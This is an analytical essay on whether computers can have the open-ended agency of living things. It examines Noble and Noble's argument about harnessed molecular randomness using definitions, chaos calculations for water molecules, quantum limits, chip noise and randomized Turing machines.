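# Whether computation can capture the open-ended agency of living systems

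## The case against agency in computers, and the terms it uses

Biological agency is a living thing's capacity to act on its surroundings for goals that arise from its need to keep itself alive. On most accounts, a bacterium that swims towards sugar has this capacity and a stone that rolls downhill does not. Some biologists and philosophers hold that no computer program can have agency, however capable it becomes, because living things keep producing new behaviour in a way that no set of rules can match. Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* lists several scientists and philosophers who defend versions of this view, and criticises many looser versions for relying on "outdated or poorly defined notions" of what a machine is. The version easiest to state precisely comes from the physiologist brothers Denis Noble of Oxford and Raymond Noble of University College London.

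Organisms consist mostly of water, which Noble and Noble describe in *Water, not silicon, has to be the basis of true AI* as a virtually unlimited source of random motion. The botanist Robert Brown saw that motion in 1827, when he sprinkled fine pollen dust on water and watched the particles wander under his microscope. In 1905 Einstein explained that water molecules buffet the dust from all sides. The same buffeting inside cells breaks DNA, changes how proteins fold and adds noise to the signals between nerve cells. Noble and Noble argue that organisms use this randomness at every level, from molecules to social life, and this is their main reason for thinking that purely deterministic algorithms cannot represent an organism. The atoms in a solid silicon chip vibrate but do not wander, so computing on silicon cannot harness chance "to the same, essentially unlimited, degree". They doubt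 that random-number routines in the software would make up the difference.

That passage claims both that cells have a large supply of random molecular motion and that organisms use it. Noble and Bourret (2026), in *The principles of systems biology*, estimate that a bacterium of 1 by 4 micrometres contains around 20 billion water molecules. (A rod of that size would hold nearer 70 billion if water filled 70 per cent of it, so the estimate is, if anything, too low.) They acknowledge that many of these molecules cling to larger ones and move less freely, though the cell's water as a whole still behaves much like pure water. But the water in a kettle also has plenty of Brownian motion and has no agency, so the argument has to rest on what organisms do with the motion.

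### How the claim arose

The argument began with a question about whether artificial intelligence might become hostile. Randolph Kent, a fellow at the London think tank RUSI, put it to Ali Hossaini, now of King's College London, in 2016, as Hossaini (2025) recalls in *Special Issue, "What AI Can Learn from Biology"*. Hossaini's resulting article, *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025), argues that the danger comes from machines that acquire agency, whether or not they are highly intelligent. *RUSI Journal* published it in 2019 with responses from four biologists: the Nobles, and Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein, who stress the material side of life. The journal *Organisms* republished the exchange in 2025.

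Responding in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, Noble and Noble (2025) agree that agency is what matters but deny that AI as currently conceived has any. They leave open the possibility of artificial agency, writing that replicating what organisms do with chance is "not impossible" but "may be difficult", and that it would raise the question of whether the resulting system was alive. They call for regulation before anyone succeeds. The accompanying abstract makes a stronger claim, that algorithmic systems "cannot replicate this multi-level process" even when they incorporate randomness. The argument better supports the more cautious position in the body of the article.

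Water plays no part in the argument of that response, but it is prominent in the brothers' other statements. IAI News' *Denis Noble*, which reports a talk he gave at a London festival, contrasts computers, which are "determinate machines", with creatures of chance. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Noble retells a story from one of the brothers' books about a robot named Julie, who asks her maker whether she could be made of water like her boyfriend. The maker does not know how to build computers out of water, which took nature 3 billion years. Asked about water-based computers a moment later, Noble himself says that they are not impossible, but that nature took a long time to make them. The brothers' position has therefore stayed fairly steady. They hold that agency in a machine would require a very different kind of machine, which nobody yet knows how to make.

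### The argument in four premises

The Nobles do not number their steps. Set out formally, the case runs like this:

1. Nobody can predict the microstate of a cell, that is, the exact condition of every particle in it at one moment. *Physical calculation tests this.*
2. Organisms use this unpredictability. *Experiments on cells and animals test this.*
3. Open-ended agency, meaning agency that can go on producing new kinds of behaviour without a fixed limit, needs it. *Philosophical argument tests this, and so would any artificial system that showed such agency without it.*
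4. Algorithms on silicon cannot supply it. *Theorems about computation, simulations of cells and experiments with artificial systems test this.*

Therefore such systems lack open-ended agency.

The conclusion follows only if "it" means the same thing throughout the argument, and its meaning may shift. If "it" means only unpredictability, premise 4 is the one to challenge, since engineers can connect a computer to a source of physical noise. If "it" means unpredictability that an organism has harnessed across many levels, which is closer to what the Nobles write, premise 4 becomes more plausible. But premise 1 then gives the conclusion much less support, because an organism might harness variation even if a physicist could in principle have predicted that variation.

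### Microstates and prediction

If ten coins lie on a table, their exact sequence of heads and tails is the microstate. "Five heads" is a macrostate, a coarse description that many microstates share, in this case 252 of the 1,024 possible sequences. Temperature is a macrostate of a gas, and the number of copies of a given protein is a macrostate of a cell. People can sometimes predict a macrostate while knowing almost nothing about the microstate, as when they predict that a cup of tea will cool.

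Discussions of life and computation often confuse three further properties with one another. A system is *deterministic* if its present state allows only one future, whether or not anyone can work it out. It is *predictable* if some observer could work out its future before it happens. A problem is *computable* if some algorithm gives the right answer for every input.

In classical mechanics, a coin toss is deterministic because the launch settles how the coin lands, but the people watching cannot predict the result. Big Think's *Why organisms are more than machines* makes the same point about the whole universe through the physicist Laplace: Newton's laws would give certainty to anyone who knew the position and momentum of every particle, but only a superbeing or a "godlike computer" could know them. Radioactive decay is the reverse case, because on the standard reading of quantum theory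 nothing determines when a given atom will decay, yet physicists can predict with great accuracy that half of a large sample will have decayed after one half-life.

*Free Agency and Determinism* distinguishes computational irreducibility from uncomputability, though both make an agent hard to predict. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible when nobody can skip any of its steps and still arrive at the same result. Such a process may be deterministic and computable throughout, but a forecaster must run every step, preferably on a faster machine. A question is uncomputable when no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. For example, every computer program either stops eventually or runs forever, but no algorithm can correctly determine which for all programs. The term applies only to questions with endlessly many inputs. The state of one particular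 cell at noon tomorrow is a single answer, so it is computable in the trivial sense that some program prints it, although the difficulty is knowing which program.

The Nobles' published claim is that *choice* is inherently unpredictable, even in principle, which is different from claiming that no computer could predict a cell's microstate. *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* comes closest to the claim about computers. It argues that a system of about 100 quantum bits, the two-state units in which physicists describe quantum systems, has 2<sup>100</sup> possible outcomes, or roughly 10<sup>30</sup>, and that calculating all their probabilities is in general beyond any machine that engineers could build. Accurately describing the electrons in one protein would take more than 100 quantum bits, so the paper concludes that an outside observer cannot in general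 predict even the probabilities of what a living organism will do.

Going from that last protein to the whole organism is a large leap, because the bound concerns the complete list of outcomes in the general case, and an observer who wants only a macrostate may not need that list. Premise 1 applies the same reasoning to the microstate of a cell, where it seems safer because a microstate leaves nothing out. But this is an extension of the argument and should not be attributed to the Nobles' account.

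Noble and Noble deny that choices are determined, which is a stronger claim than that they are hard to forecast. They discuss Donald MacKay, who argued in 1960 that no prediction of a normal choice can be binding on the person who has yet to make it. MacKay allowed that the same person, watching a film of his own brain processes afterwards, could agree with onlookers that his physical past was determined. Noble and Noble reply that because chance enters into the choice, re-running the film "would not necessarily lead to the same outcome". Brownian motion alone does not establish this. Molecules that obeyed Newton's laws exactly would buffet a grain of dust just as irregularly as real ones do, yet a second run from the same microstate would repeat the first. For the film to end differently, something further, such as quantum chance, would have to make a difference at the scale of a choice.

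### Chance, real and manufactured

Variation is *stochastic*, or noisy, when only probabilities can describe it. A physicist can give the odds that one of Brown's grains will be within some distance of its starting point after a minute, but can't predict its path. This leaves open whether the grain's motion is truly undetermined or the physicist merely lacks the details. Calude and Longo also leave this open in *Classical, Quantum and Biological Randomness as Relative Unpredictability*, where they define randomness as unpredictability with respect to a given theory and measurement. Under this definition, the grain's path is random for someone who measures the grain and ignores the molecules.

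*Pseudorandom* numbers come from a deterministic algorithm but pass tests for randomness. A toy generator might start with 7 and repeatedly multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. The resulting sequence, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on, looks haphazard, but anyone who knows the rule and the starting number can predict all of it, and it returns to 7 after sixteen steps. This toy would fail any serious test. Practical generators use the same idea with far larger numbers and better formulas, and most of the random-number routines that the Nobles doubt work this way.

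In the case against agency in computers, "harnessing stochasticity" means that organisms increase noise, constrain it and select among its products to serve their own ends. The main example is the immune system. When immune cells meet an unfamiliar invader, they sharply increase the mutation rate in one small region of their DNA, produce many variant antibodies, and multiply the ones that fit.

The Nobles contrast this with a "purely stochastic" system, which they define as one in which all states are equally possible, like the throws of fair dice. Few statisticians would accept so narrow a definition, since a loaded die is stochastic too. Unequal odds therefore do not separate life from ordinary chance, and a programmer can produce them in one line of code. The immune case remains distinctive because the organism itself increases the noise and keeps the results that serve it.

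Premise 3 makes this harnessing essential. Noble writes in *Modern physiology vindicates Darwin's dream* that if organisms merely underwent chance and did not use it, they would have no faculty of choice and "would be automata", because purposive behaviour depends on choice. The step that most needs defending is the claim that choice depends on noise and not on a sufficiently rich deterministic process. The IAI News report of his talk also noted that why stochastic processes entail freedom remained an open question.

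### Two meanings of "agent"

Engineers use the word "agent" in a much thinner sense. Hossaini quotes the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines an agent as something that perceives and acts in an environment, and a rational agent as one that acts to get the best expected outcome. A thermostat is an agent by this definition because it senses the temperature and switches the boiler, though the householder has chosen the target temperature.

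Biologists require more of an agent. *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (Ball, 2023) cites a definition by the biologist Sonia Sultan and colleagues as typical. They define agency as a system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets. Ball also reports three conditions from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, who hold that an agent must be physically distinct from its environment, cause its own actions to some degree, and have goals. A bacterium follows a rising concentration of food and ignores gradients that make no difference to its survival. On this view, the food matters to the bacterium in a way that 20 degrees does not matter to the thermostat. Ball writes that a programmed robot has only a "pseudo-agency", because its designer supplies the goal.

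Some critics doubt that the biological sense of agency is useful. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* reports that no agreed definition exists, and describes a 2025 critique by James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, who call biological agency "a concept without a research program". They argue that the term either renames things biologists already study, such as an organism's ability to vary its response, or refers vaguely to a power that explains nothing. Sultan replies that agency in her sense is a physical outcome of natural processes, involves no conscious desire, and can be tested for.

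The Nobles' own definition raises a separate difficulty. They write that agents choose and anticipate the choices of others, and do so creatively, "not simply by following a predetermined algorithm". Read strictly, this excludes any system that follows an algorithm, so no experiment with computers could count against their conclusion or be needed to support it. The definition at the start, action for goals that arise from a system's need to keep itself going, leaves the question open, so it is better for testing the argument.

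### What "open-ended" can mean

A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on never runs out of new numbers, but nobody would call it creative. The weakest useful sense of open-endedness therefore requires new *kinds* of behaviour or form, without a fixed limit. A stronger sense also requires that nobody can list the possibilities in advance. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) goes further and says that living beings can behave and evolve in ways that are not foreseeable even in principle, and that this is what it means to have agency.

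The stronger senses do not follow from the weak one just because the number of possibilities is huge. The Nobles describe the variety of antibodies as unlimited. A stretch of protein 100 amino acids long, with 20 kinds possible at each position, has 20<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, about 10<sup>130</sup>. No computer could store that list, but a simple rule generates it. To show that life's possibilities cannot be listed in a stronger sense, one must argue that no such rule exists for the things that matter, such as *affordances*, the uses that an object offers to a particular organism.

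The Nobles' comparison between games has the same weakness. They say agency in organisms is more like poker than chess, because in chess the types of move are restricted and known. But the types of move in poker are just as restricted. Although hidden cards and bluffing make a hand hard to predict, every legal deal and bet could still be listed beforehand. Poker is therefore a good example of unpredictability, but not of a game whose moves cannot be listed. The Nobles seem to sense this, since they go on to ask what would happen if the game had no such rules at all.

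### Algorithms, and three ways to capture a living thing

An algorithm is a finite set of exact rules that a Turing machine can carry out. The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table. For each internal state and each symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. To add one to a binary number such as 1011, the machine starts at the right-hand end, turns each 1 into 0 as it moves left, and at the first 0 or blank square writes 1 and stops, which gives 1100. *When prediction fails* compares living things to Turing machines because they have definite internal states that change in response to signals, and because they read and write DNA and RNA, but it warns against taking the likeness too literally.

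Premise 4 combines two conditions, that the system runs an algorithm and that it runs on silicon, and it matters which one is supposed to rule the system out. If the problem is silicon, the same program might escape the objection on a water-based computer, as Denis Noble's remarks about such computers roughly suggest. Changing the material would not help if the problem is the algorithm. A working computer also isn't always deterministic just because its program is, since a machine that takes readings from a noisy sensor can go more than one way from the same starting state. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* considers this possibility for programs that generate text, and suggests that their indeterminism, together with complexity, could allow open-endedness. That position is close to accepting premise 3 and rejecting premise 4.

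The Nobles anticipate part of this. They argue that an AI system with added randomness would still be a tool, because humans put the randomness there and the system did not develop it for itself. This objection is about where the randomness comes from and whose purposes it serves, so it would stand even if the randomness were quantum.

*The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences* makes the bolder claim that a computational biology could perform only deduction, so organisms, which plainly generalise from experience, must do more than compute. This argument fails because a program that fits a line to past measurements and forecasts the next one performs induction while following exact rules at every step.

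To "capture" a living thing in computation could mean three things, which a mathematical model described by Noble and Bourret can illustrate. It simulates the cells that set the heart's rhythm. The rhythm continues as long as the simulated voltage across the cell membrane can vary, and stops when the modellers hold the voltage constant. *Individual prediction* would require such a model to give the exact moment at which one ion channel, a pore in the membrane, will open in one particular rabbit. *Statistical reproduction* would require it to match the range and odds of what such cells do, for example their average rate of beating and how much that rate varies. *Realisation* would require a thing of the same kind as the cells, something that really paces a heart.

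An electronic pacemaker, which has no working parts made of water, arguably meets the last demand. *Functionalists*, who hold that a mental capacity depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, would say something similar about minds. *Organicists*, who hold that an organism's capacities depend on both its organisation as a living whole and its particular materials, would reply that the pacemaker copies one job of a heart cell but leaves out *self-production*, or autopoiesis, the cell's continual production of its own parts and boundary. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* shows how much the choice of sense matters. It concedes that algorithms can emulate self-production at some level, but it also endorses arguments that every such simulation must be incomplete, and in any case it refuses to count the emulation as agency.

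The four premises start from a failure to predict what an individual will do and end with the claim that computers cannot realise agency. That claim doesn't follow from the failure of prediction alone, because two systems can be of the same kind even if neither can predict the other. For example, a bacterium can't predict what its sister cell will do, molecule by molecule, though both are bacteria.

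## Physical calculations: how far ahead a cell's molecules can be predicted

Physicists can use arithmetic to test premise 1, that nobody can predict the microstate of a cell. Any forecast of molecular motion begins with some error in the molecules' positions. Collisions enlarge the error, and once it is as wide as a molecule, the forecast fails because it is then wrong about which molecules collide. For the water in a bacterium, this takes less than a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), even if the forecaster begins with the best knowledge quantum theory permits. The premise is therefore true by a very wide margin, but it holds equally for nonliving matter such as a glass of water.

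### How collisions multiply an error

Suppose a small ball flies at a fixed round target of radius *r*, and a forecaster has the ball's sideways position wrong by a tiny distance δ. The ball strikes the target about δ away from the expected point, where the surface is turned through an angle of about δ/*r*. Reflection doubles this angle, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by 2δ/*r*. If it then flies a distance *l* to its next collision, this adds 2*l*δ/*r* to the original error of δ. Each collision therefore multiplies the error by about 1 + 2*l*/*r*, which is roughly the free path (the distance between collisions) divided by the molecule's radius. After *n* collisions the error is δ(1 + 2*l*/*r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) applies this formula to air, water and billiard tables.

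In *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, Givental (2026) calculates how quickly errors grow in predicting the motion of air molecules. The molecules are about 3 × 10<sup>-10</sup> metres across, move at about 500 metres a second and collide some 5 billion times a second, so they travel about 10<sup>-7</sup> metres between collisions. That distance is about 300 times their width, so an error in a molecule's position grows about 300-fold at a typical collision. Because some flights are short and some collisions shrink the error, Givental lowers the factor to 10 to be safe. Even then, an error of 10<sup>-35</sup> metres grows to the width of a molecule in 25 collisions, or 5 billionths of a second. Givental chose this starting error because it is the Planck length, below which many physicists doubt that distance has any meaning.

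Givental also simulated a ball on a table 4 metres square with a round post, 1 metre in radius, at the centre. He launched the ball twice in exactly the same way, but made the post's radius 10<sup>-35</sup> metres larger the second time. At 20 metres a second, the two paths visibly separated after about 9 seconds, between the 29th and 30th bounces off the post. Friction would stop a real ball before then, as he acknowledges, but gas molecules keep moving.

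Better measurement helps very little when errors grow this way. If each collision multiplies the error by ten, measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by one collision. Givental gives the example of an imaginary asteroid. If astronomers know its position to within 1,000 kilometres, their forecast is useless after ten years. Improving the measurement by 41 orders of magnitude, down to the Planck length, would extend the forecast to a little over 90 years.

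### Borel's gram and Berry's electron

Even a tiny disturbance can change the paths of molecules. In 1914 the French mathematician Émile Borel considered moving one gram of matter by one centimetre at the distance of Sirius. He concluded that the resulting change in gravity would put the molecules of a gas on Earth on completely different paths well within a second.

By Givental's figures for air, Borel's "well within a second" was a large understatement. Only the difference in pull between neighbouring molecules matters, because an equal pull on every molecule would move them all together. For two molecules one free path apart, moving the gram changes that difference by about 10<sup>-89</sup> metres per second squared. In the fifth of a nanosecond between collisions, this shifts one molecule relative to the other by about 2 × 10<sup>-109</sup> metres. The shift has to grow about 10<sup>99</sup>-fold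 to reach the width of a molecule. At 300-fold per collision that takes 40 collisions, and at the cautious tenfold rate it takes about 100, which is 20 nanoseconds.

Michael Berry replaced the gram with a single electron at the edge of the observable universe in an example he published in 1978. According to Givental, Berry credited the example to Boris Chirikov. Hammett, in a teaching note on chaos, puts the result at about 60 collisions between air molecules. The same check, with the electron 10 billion light years away, gives a first shift of about 2 × 10<sup>-145</sup> metres and, if the shift grows 300-fold at each collision, a result of 55 collisions, close to Hammett's figure. Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* also gives 60 collisions but says they would take milliseconds. At 5 billion collisions a second, they take about 12 nanoseconds.

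The examples show that a forecaster who used Newton's equations would have to include everything in the observable universe. No one could trace a real influence from one electron to a draught in a room, though, because the first shifts in both examples are far smaller than the Planck length.

### The water in a bacterium

A small bacterium has a volume of about one cubic micrometre, a third that of Noble and Bourret's rod-shaped cell, and holds about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> water molecules. Describing one molecule as a rigid body takes twelve numbers, three each for its position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. At the usual 64 bits per number, describing all the water takes about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, or 2 terabytes, which an ordinary hard disk could hold. Including proteins, DNA and salts would not greatly increase the total.

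A snapshot can therefore be stored, but it quickly goes out of date. The free path is a poor guide to how quickly, because molecules in a liquid are nearly always in contact with their neighbours. Researchers instead simulate the liquid twice from slightly different starting positions and measure how fast the two runs separate. *Lyapunov instability of fluids composed of rigid diatomic molecules* defines the largest *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, as the time-averaged logarithmic rate at which such neighbouring trajectories move apart. An error therefore grows in proportion to e<sup>λ*t*</sup>. If λ is positive, the system is chaotic, meaning that errors grow exponentially even though the equations are deterministic.

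*On the strong influence of molecular interactions over large distances* (Pfennig, 2018) reports that when a single molecule in simulated liquid water was displaced very slightly, the displacement grew tenfold every 0.23 picoseconds, a Lyapunov exponent of about 10 per picosecond. *Strong Influence of Molecular Interactions over Large Distances and Its Consequences* (Pfennig, 2019) gives the growth curve for water at 37°C, a temperature that suits many bacteria. With Albrecht and Phillips's figures for water, the billiard-ball formula gives slower growth, 4.6-fold per collision and tenfold in about 1.8 picoseconds. The simulation is probably the better guide, because Albrecht and Phillips's model treats water as a thin gas with more than a picosecond between collisions, whereas *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* (Ellis, 2023) cites 10<sup>13</sup> collisions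 a second, or ten per picosecond, between water and a single biomolecule.

Pfennig's rate leads directly to a prediction horizon, the time until an error reaches 0.3 nanometres, about the width of a water molecule:

| Error in each starting position | Comparison | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-12</sup> m | a hundredth of an atom's width | 0.6 ps |
| 10<sup>-15</sup> m | roughly the width of a proton | 1.3 ps |
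| 10<sup>-35</sup> m | the Planck length | 5.9 ps |
| 10<sup>-100</sup> m | no physical meaning | 21 ps |

Each further picosecond of prediction requires starting values about 22,000 times more precise, or 14 more bits for every number on the list. With twelve numbers for every molecule, that adds about half a terabyte per picosecond. A fast-growing bacterium divides in about 20 minutes, and predicting the motion of its water molecules from one division to the next would require about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> decimal places in every starting value. Water inside a cell is more crowded than water in a simulation and may be somewhat less chaotic, but halving the exponent would only double how far ahead the molecules could be predicted.

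Pfennig also calculates that any particle in the universe affects any molecule within 33 picoseconds of its influence arriving. That allows 143 tenfold steps, close to the number required for Berry's electron. Borel's and Berry's conclusion therefore also holds in water, where the effect occurs about a thousand times sooner than in air.

### The quantum floor

The lower rows of the table are unattainable because quantum theory does not allow a molecule's position and speed both to be that precise. Albrecht and Phillips calculate the smallest uncertainty possible at the next collision. If a molecule starts in a very narrow region, its sideways speed is very uncertain, and the region spreads widely before the collision. A wider starting region spreads more slowly but adds more uncertainty at the outset. The total is smallest when the two contributions are equal, and for water this minimum is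 1.3 × 10<sup>-10</sup> metres, nearly half of the 3 × 10<sup>-10</sup> metres they take as the molecule's radius.

By their formula, quantum uncertainty determines which molecule takes part in the next collision after 0.6 collisions in water and after a negative number of collisions in air. A result below one means the formula has broken down, as they note, because there is no period of predictable motion for it to describe. If the error grows at Pfennig's rate instead, the horizon in water is a little under 0.1 picoseconds.

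*Collapses and Avoiding Wave Function Spreading* (2014) examines the same limit through how precisely someone would have to place a set of discs for them to keep hitting their intended partners. It concludes that such precision is impractical in classical physics and impossible in quantum physics. By the uncertainty principle, such exact positions would require enormous momenta and energies, and gravity would collapse the whole system into a black hole.

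The information needed to specify a cell's molecular state is also limited. Standard tables give the entropy of liquid water as about 70 joules per mole per kelvin, or about 12 bits per molecule. This is roughly the information needed to pick out one quantum state among all those compatible with the water's temperature and pressure. For the whole bacterium, it comes to about 35 gigabytes. A classical forecast would need quadrillions of decimal places, which do not correspond to anything in the cell.

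These estimates take the initial uncertainty from quantum mechanics and the growth rate from classical mechanics. Mixing the two theories needs some defence, because an isolated quantum system cannot be chaotic (Berry 2001, *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*). The Schrödinger equation keeps the overlap between any two quantum states constant, so nearly identical states stay nearly identical, an effect known as the quantum suppression of chaos.

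But this does not make the molecules predictable, because the state spreads over many possible arrangements. *Probability and Irreversibility in Modern Statistical Mechanics* (2021) analyses a box of gas whose molecules start out sharply localised, and finds that it rapidly becomes "a massively entangled and massively delocalised mess". A forecaster could in principle know that state exactly and still be unable to say where a given molecule will turn up, and cells are not isolated systems in any case.

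### Computing power, measurement and real chance

People who say that no computer could predict a cell's microstate may have in mind limits on computing power, limits on measurement or real chance in nature. Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, at least for a classical model. If a program needs 10,000 operations to move one molecule forward by a femtosecond, a thousandth of a picosecond, then simulating the whole bacterium for a picosecond takes about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. The largest supercomputers can perform more than that in a second, at least in theory. The number of decimal places needed grows only in proportion to the length of the forecast, so the work grows steeply but not exponentially. A full quantum description requires far more computation, and the argument about the 2<sup>100</sup> outcomes of 100 quantum bits applies to it.

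Measurement fails much earlier, because locating something to within a given distance requires light of about that wavelength, and shorter wavelengths carry more energy per photon. Light with a wavelength of one picometre would be fine enough for the first row of the table, but each photon carries about 1.2 million electronvolts, and about 5 electronvolts are enough to break a bond in a water molecule. An experimenter who measured every molecule this way would gain about half a picosecond of forecast, but would destroy the bacterium before the forecast began.

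Both of these obstacles would remain in a fully deterministic world. Whether the world also contains real chance depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. On the standard reading, a measurement makes the quantum state collapse to one outcome, which nothing determines beforehand. On the many-worlds reading, the state never collapses and every outcome occurs in some branch, so the state as a whole evolves deterministically. On the pilot-wave reading, particles follow exact paths, but observers cannot know them in enough detail to forecast. All three readings give the same odds in ordinary experiments, and forecasts of a cell's molecules fail under all three. Albrecht and Phillips say in a footnote that their argument, which traces all practical randomness to quantum fluctuations, works for some interpretations but not others.

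Some authors too quickly infer real chance from failed prediction. Pfennig writes that molecular behaviour is unpredictable even on a strictly deterministic view, "and thus has to be regarded random". This is reasonable if "random" means unpredictable relative to a theory and a measurement, as it does for Calude and Longo, but it does not show that the molecules have more than one possible future. Givental draws the stronger conclusion that the mechanical universe is not bound for one particular future, because exact positions are mathematical idealisations that correspond to nothing physical. But a theory without exact positions can still be deterministic, as the Schrödinger equation is, so his argument also depends, as he partly acknowledges, on his view that quantum outcomes are inherently random.

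If quantum collapse is real and MacKay's film were re-run from the same quantum state, the water molecules in the person's brain would depart from their original paths within a picosecond. The calculation does not determine whether the person would choose differently.

### Ellis on open systems

So far the calculation has mostly treated the bacterium as a sealed drop, and the mathematician George Ellis objects to treating organisms this way. *The Dynamical Emergence of Biology From Physics* (Ellis and Kopel, 2019) explains that in classical physics, a system's later state depends on both its earlier state and its context, meaning the constraints that act on it. For example, a pendulum's current position and speed, together with the length of its rod, determine its whole future swing because the length stays the same.

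An organism's internal state alone never determines what it will do next, because the constraints inside it keep changing in response to events elsewhere. For example, a hormone from another part of the body binds to a receptor on a cell's surface, which sets off a chain of signals that switches some process inside the cell on or off. Even if physics were fully deterministic, someone who knew only the state of every particle inside the cell could not predict this change, because the hormone was still outside the cell.

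That much is hard to dispute. Ellis goes further and concludes that no level of physics is causally complete by itself, because the organism also influences its molecules. A reductionist can simply reply that the system should include the cell's surroundings. The hormone consists of particles too, so a list of all the particles in this larger system would include it, and in classical physics the system would have only one possible future.

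The disagreement is smaller than it looks because of how Ellis defines causation. He counts anything that makes a difference to an outcome as a cause, so the hormone can cause an ion to move without any gap in the physics of the particles. He also sets aside the question premise 1 raises, which is whether lower-level laws would uniquely predict higher-level behaviour. His point about openness therefore makes forecasting harder, since the forecaster must also measure the surroundings, but it isn't specific to living things. Ellis and Kopel note that a burning candle is also an open system far from equilibrium.

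### The same calculation for a glass of water and a chip

The estimate for the bacterium did not depend on its being alive. It used the mass, size and speed of water molecules and the rate at which liquid water amplifies errors, which are all the same in a glass of water. The glass has about 10<sup>14</sup> times as many molecules, so describing its microstate takes far more numbers, and predictions of that microstate fail just as quickly. If microstate unpredictability were a sign of agency, the glass would show that sign at least as strongly as the bacterium.

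The objection also applies to the silicon chip, though the Nobles' contrast with water has some force. The chip's atoms do not wander, so a forecaster can say roughly where each one will be next week, which nobody can do for a liquid. But a microstate includes the exact position and speed of every atom and electron, and in a warm chip these soon become unpredictable too, because solids can also be chaotic. *Lyapunov instability of fluids composed of rigid diatomic molecules* reports that in simple simulated materials the largest exponent peaks at the density where fluid turns to solid. *Lyapunov Exponent and the Solid-Fluid Phase Transition* notes that the full set of exponents has a different shape in solids and in fluids, so the two are chaotic in different ways. A piece of silicon one centimetre square and half a millimetre thick contains about 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> atoms, and no computer,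 including the one that contains the chip, could forecast their exact motion.

Computers nevertheless give the same answer every time because their logical states are macrostates, each covering an enormous number of arrangements of electrons. A chip might treat any voltage below 0.3 volts as a 0 and any voltage above 0.7 volts as a 1. Thermal motion does disturb the voltage, typically by about 6 millivolts on a very small part of a circuit with a capacitance of a tenth of a femtofarad. The disturbance would have to be nearly 50 times that size to turn a 0 volt signal into something other than a 0, and the chance of this at any given moment is far below one in 10<sup>400</sup>. Errors in working chips come mostly from other causes, such as stray radiation, and engineers add check bits to memory to catch many of them.

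The chip also removes small errors before they can build up, whereas collisions between molecules amplify them. A logic gate that turns 0 into 1 puts out almost the same voltage whether its input is exactly 0 or 0.1 volts, so the next gate receives a nearly clean signal. A clock makes the circuit wait until the voltages have settled before it uses them. Albrecht and Phillips imagine simulating a gas of billiard balls on a computer built well enough to keep quantum fluctuations out of its logical steps entirely. Every fluctuation in the simulated gas would come from information in the starting state, so rerunning the program from that state would reproduce them all. The two add that chance could still enter through the person who chose the starting state. Even without quantum fluctuations, some deterministic programs are unpredictable for mathematical reasons.

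The remaining difference between chips and cells is how far molecular events can affect larger ones. Engineers design most chips so that such events don't affect the logic, although they can let noise in at a chosen point. Cells lack this barrier in some places. Albrecht and Phillips illustrate this with a coin toss. Nerve signals vary in timing by about a millisecond, which other researchers have attributed to random changes in the number of open ion channels. Albrecht and Phillips trace those changes to the buffeting of water molecules, and so to quantum uncertainty. They calculate that a millisecond's variation at the throw and at the catch changes the coin's spin by about half a turn, enough to decide between heads and tails.

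The coin illustration is weaker than it looks, because their figures imply a coin that turns more than 600 times a second, many times faster than anyone tosses one. At 40 turns a second, the same variation in timing would change the coin's rotation by only about a thirtieth of a turn. They also say they have probably left out significant factors. The route from ion channel to behaviour is still physically plausible, and some philosophers think this kind of coupling between scales matters for agency.

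Much molecular noise also averages out. Hammett gives the example of weather, where chaos may determine whether it rains in New York on 28 or 30 July but can't make it snow there in July. Ellis and Kopel remark that heartbeats and breathing are regular although the molecular processes behind them are noisy. A cell's microstate can therefore become unpredictable within a picosecond while much of what the cell does remains easy to predict. Small events can also have large-scale effects in nonliving systems. According to Albrecht and Phillips's formula, quantum uncertainty determines which ball is hit next after about eight collisions on an ordinary billiard table.

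## Mathematical results: what randomness adds to a computer

According to Premise 4, algorithms on silicon cannot supply what open-ended agency needs. Theorems establish what a Turing machine can do with and without a source of chance, so they can test the part about algorithms. Noble (2010), in *Biophysics and systems biology*, gives two reasons for placing organisms beyond the Turing machine. First, cells in the same tissue make a given protein in widely varying amounts, and he writes that this chance variation is incompatible with a "determinate Turing machine". Second, the amounts vary continuously, whereas a digital code changes in discrete steps. Citing the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann, who holds that analogue processing can exceed the Turing machine's limits, he concludes that organisms are at least "super-Turing" in this sense.

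Noble is right that a Turing machine without a source of chance gives the same output whenever it starts from the same tape, and that cells do not behave this way. But a programmer can give the machine flips of a fair coin. Suppose a gene has a one-in-three chance of switching on in the next minute. One third in binary is 0.010101..., and the machine can read its coin flips as binary digits, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. It compares the two strings digit by digit until they differ, and switches the simulated gene on if the coin's digit is smaller. The gene switches on with a probability of exactly one third, and the procedure takes two flips on average. It works for any probability whose binary digits an algorithm can produce.

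Noble thinks that organisms can be simulated to some extent. He writes in the same article that heart simulations are good enough to help drug companies study how drugs act.

### Turing's reply about the nervous system

Turing (1950) had already answered an objection much like Noble's second reason. A small error about the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it, so critics might say that a digital machine, which moves between separate states, could never mimic a nervous system. Turing accepted that the nervous system is not such a machine, but denied that the difference would show in his imitation game, in which an interrogator types questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart.

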